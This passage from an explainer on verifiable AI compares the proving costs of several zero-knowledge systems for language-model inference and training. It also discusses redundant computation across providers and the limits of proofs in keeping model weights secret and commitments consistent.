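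*Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) collects the costs of existing systems. The figures allow only a rough comparison because they come from different hardware and security settings.

| System | What it proves | Model | Cost of creating the proof |
|---|---|---|---|
| zkLLM | One pass through 2,048 tokens | 13 billion parameters | 803 seconds on one GPU |
| DeepProve | A whole generated answer | Gemma 3, 270 million parameters | Up to 86 tokens a minute on an ordinary server |
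| Attestable | Generated tokens | Gemma 4, 31 billion parameters | 53 tokens a second on one H100 |
| VeriLoRA | One step of fine-tuning | 3 to 13 billion parameters | 122 to 249 seconds on one GPU |
| zkLLMPoT | A trained model's performance on inputs chosen by an auditor | 13 billion parameters | 131 seconds for 512 tokens |

Most of these systems are far too slow for an ordinary AI service. The exception is Attestable's, which runs at 53 tokens a second, faster than most people read. If other large models can match that speed, slowness will no longer be the main objection to proving a model's answers.

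Proving training is much further from being practical. VeriLoRA's proofs take about 1,000 times as long as the fine-tuning steps. With the same slowdown, proving the 17-day training run on its original chips would take about 46 years. Proofs also need a lot of memory: when Xia and colleagues proved one fine-tuning step for a 13-billion-parameter model with 2,048 tokens of input, the proof took 327 seconds on a GPU with 80 gigabytes of memory and wouldn't fit on one with 40. Checking VeriLoRA's proofs took 14–31% as long as creating them.

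zkLLMPoT avoids proving every step. It shows only that the finished model performs as well as the developer claims on the auditor's inputs, so its cost doesn't grow with the length of training. But that wouldn't tell a regulator how much computation the training used, or whether the developer had trained another model.

Having several providers run the same computation is a simpler way to avoid relying on one chip maker. If their answers differ, a referee traces the disagreement to the step where they diverged and repeats only that step. Xia and colleagues note that the method needs only one honest provider. It suits a public model better than a secret one, because every provider needs a copy of the weights.

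A zero-knowledge proof hides the weights from the customer who checks it, but the prover needs them in readable form. A cloud provider that creates the proofs could therefore give the hospital a valid one with every answer while selling copies of the developer's model. Keeping the weights from the provider would still require a TEE, which means trusting chip makers and data centres. The proof also doesn't show that the committed model is the one the developer tested, though an outside auditor could help with this. It doesn't stop the developer from giving different customers different commitments either, but a transparency log of commitments would expose this.
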